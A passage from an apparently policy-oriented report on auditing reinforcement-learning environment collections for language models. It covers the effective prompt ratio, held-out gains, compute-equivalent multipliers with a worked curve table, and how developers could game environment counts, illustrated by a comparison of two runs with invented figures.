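A varied collection can still be useless to a model that already solves everything in it. The share of tasks with both passing and failing rollouts, which *RLVE* calls the effective prompt ratio, directly measures how much of the collection is useful to the model. This share depends on the model, the number of rollouts per task and the length limit, so the record has to state all three.

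An auditor could estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points by testing a random sample of 1,000 tasks. For the model and rollout length in the first section's example, generating eight rollouts per task takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or 0.3% of the training run. The auditor could repeat the test during training to see how quickly the tasks become too easy.

A high share can still be misleading. An environment that generates ever harder multiplication problems could keep giving mixed results throughout training, but in *RLVE*, training on multiplication alone gave the worst results on held-out environments. A broken grader is even more misleading. If it accepts rollouts at random half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain both passes and failures, although the scores contain no information, so someone also has to check a sample of the grader's decisions.

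The measure also treats a barely useful task much like a very useful one. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, notes that the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance is 13 times as large at a 50% pass rate as at 2%. But in groups of 64 attempts, tasks with a 2% pass rate give mixed results 73% of the time, which is not far below the nearly 100% for tasks at 50%. Algorithms such as GRPO partly compensate for low variance by magnifying rare successes, so it is hard to tell from either the variance or the share of mixed groups how much more useful the 50% tasks are.

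### Gains on held-out environments

The most direct measure of a collection of environments is how much training on it improves a model in environments the model hasn't practised in. An old and a new collection could be compared by training a copy of the same model on each, with the same compute, and testing both copies in unfamiliar environments. The results would reflect variety, difficulty and grading together, including faults that the other measures miss.

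"Held-out" can mean different things. He et al. tested their software agents on 12 repositories that didn't overlap with the 11 used in training. They tested their web agents on new tasks, but on the same five websites used in training. They state this difference clearly, but someone who saw only two columns labelled "held-out" might assume the tests were equally demanding.

Training can also improve scores on similar tasks without helping much elsewhere. Zhang's overview cites Endless Terminals, a project that generates command-line tasks. Models trained on them improved a lot on generated tasks but did much less well on a benchmark written by people, unless they had first learned from example rollouts. A record should therefore list gains on similar tasks separately from gains on other tasks.

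The main drawback for anyone trying to limit scaling steps is that a full test comes after the model has improved. A trial run with a small model would give an earlier result, but the small model might learn nothing from tasks suited to a frontier model because it could never complete them. The most valuable new environments might therefore look worthless. A short run with the frontier model itself would be more informative, though it would begin the step that the test is supposed to predict.

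### Converting a gain into compute

A compute-equivalent gain makes the improvement from better environments easier to compare with other advances, and it is simple to calculate when two methods can reach the same score. He and colleagues used their results to decide how to divide a budget among environments, tasks, rollouts and model size. At their largest budget, this method reached a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when nearly all of the money went on extra rollouts. It could have reached 42.9% with about 60% of the budget, which is a gain of about 1.7 times (1 / 0.6). At an eighth of the largest budget, the two methods scored within about one percentage point of each other, so the gain depends on scale.

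The *RLVE* experiment with a saturated model is harder to convert into a compute multiplier. The new environments added 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while the old tasks added 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours, about 3.3 times as many. Because the old tasks never matched the gain, the data show only that the multiplier is greater than 3.3.

That lower bound counts only the extra training. The model had already undergone more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Including 20,000 of those hours brings the totals for the two runs to 21,100 and 23,600, which lowers the bound to about 1.1. Both choices are valid, but anyone publishing a multiplier has to specify which compute it includes. The bound also assumes that a GPU-hour represents a similar number of operations in both runs.

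The S-shaped curve shows why longer training on the old tasks might never produce an exact answer. Solving the curve for the compute needed to reach a score R gives

C = C<sub>mid</sub> × ((R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (A − R))<sup>1/B</sup>

As R approaches the ceiling A, the denominator approaches zero and the required compute grows without limit. No amount of compute can reach a score at or above the ceiling, so there is no finite multiplier for those scores.

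The old tasks' ceiling in the *RLVE* comparison is unknown, so the table uses curves with different ceilings, all assuming B = 2. Each curve matches the measured gain of 0.49 points after 3,600 hours.

| Largest possible gain on the old tasks | Hours needed to gain 3.37 points | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11,300 | 10 |
| 5 points | 15,700 | 14 |
| 3.5 points | 45,400 | 41 |
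| 3.37 points or less | No amount is enough | No finite value |

The same measurement is therefore consistent with a multiplier of 10 or 41, or with no multiplier at all. The lower ceilings seem more plausible because the model had already stopped improving on the old tasks. A clearer report would give scores at several amounts of compute, a multiplier at a score both collections can reach, and the estimated difference between their ceilings.

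### Secrecy and gaming

Detailed lists of environments would reveal which skills a developer is trying to teach, and suppliers often sell their work under exclusive contracts. Some measures require little of this information. An auditor could calculate the effective number of environments from each one's share of rollouts and publish only the result. Calculating a Vendi score would require access to the environments, but the auditor could do so inside the company. Everyone would have to agree on the similarity measure in advance, because a developer could otherwise choose one that produced a favorable score.

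How others used a count of environments would affect whether a developer tried to raise or lower it. A developer that wanted to impress customers might rename tools or change the format of their output to create "new" environments. One trying to stay below an agreed limit would put 50 applications inside one simulated company and count it as a single environment. Ignoring all changes to tool names and output formats would be a mistake, though, because Bai, Song and colleagues found that varying the harness helps models work in unfamiliar harnesses.

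Weighting environments by their share of rollouts makes variety harder to exaggerate. If a developer with one real environment added nine decoys and gave each 1% of the rollouts, it would use 9% of its rollouts on decoys and raise the effective number of environments only from 1 to 1.65. A developer could still understate variety by combining several applications into one environment, which takes no extra rollouts, so an auditor would have to inspect what the largest environments contain.

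Training on tasks that copy a capability benchmark's format and typical problems can raise a model's score without a similar improvement elsewhere, even if none of the exact questions appear in training. Zhang reports that most projects check for overlap only roughly, for example by excluding certain repositories or relying on release dates, and rarely compare the meaning of the tasks. Auditors could keep their own held-out environments private and replace them regularly, but they would then face the same building costs as developers.

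### Two runs with the same compute

Suppose a developer trains two models from the same starting point with the same algorithm. Each run has 10,000 tasks and 64 rollouts per task, like the example in the first section, and trains on every rollout. The figures in the record below are invented, except for the effective numbers, which are calculated from the shares of rollouts.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
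|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning compute | 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies running at once | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Environments listed by the developer | 1,000 | 160 |
| Spending on environments and tasks | $5 million | $1 million |
| Distinct environments | 125 | 160 |
| Effective number, from shares of rollouts | 4.3 | 160 |
| Vendi score | 3.8 | 93 |
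| Tasks with mixed results, start to end | 60% to 15% | 50% to 40% |
| Accepted rollouts that are wrong | 25% | 3% |
| Gain on new tasks in the training environments | 20 points | 12 points |
| Gain on held-out environments | 2 points | 9 points |

In run A, one environment receives 80% of the rollouts and the other 124 share the rest equally. Run B divides its rollouts equally among its 160 environments. The Vendi scores weight each environment by its share of rollouts and use an assumed similarity of 0.2 for every pair.

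Run A looks at least as large as run B in each of the first five rows. It also starts with more mixed results, partly because its grader accepts some wrong answers, which makes some groups of failures look mixed. A developer that published only those figures and the 20-point gain could make the weaker run look like the more ambitious one.

Three kinds of evidence together distinguish the two runs. The shares of rollouts across distinct environments show that run B trained on a much wider range. The mixed results, together with the check on the grader, show that it kept receiving useful feedback. The held-out gain shows that the extra variety and better feedback improved the model. Without the held-out test, an auditor couldn't rule out the problem Zhu and colleagues found, in which a more varied collection makes a model worse. If the two runs had used different algorithms, the held-out gain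 alone couldn't show whether the environments were responsible.

An auditor could estimate the planned effective number, the initial share of mixed results and the grader's error rate before the full run. A large change in any of them from one model to the next would justify a closer look, even if the compute stayed the same. Predicting how many points a change would add is harder because it would require similar records from earlier models, and no developer has published a complete set.
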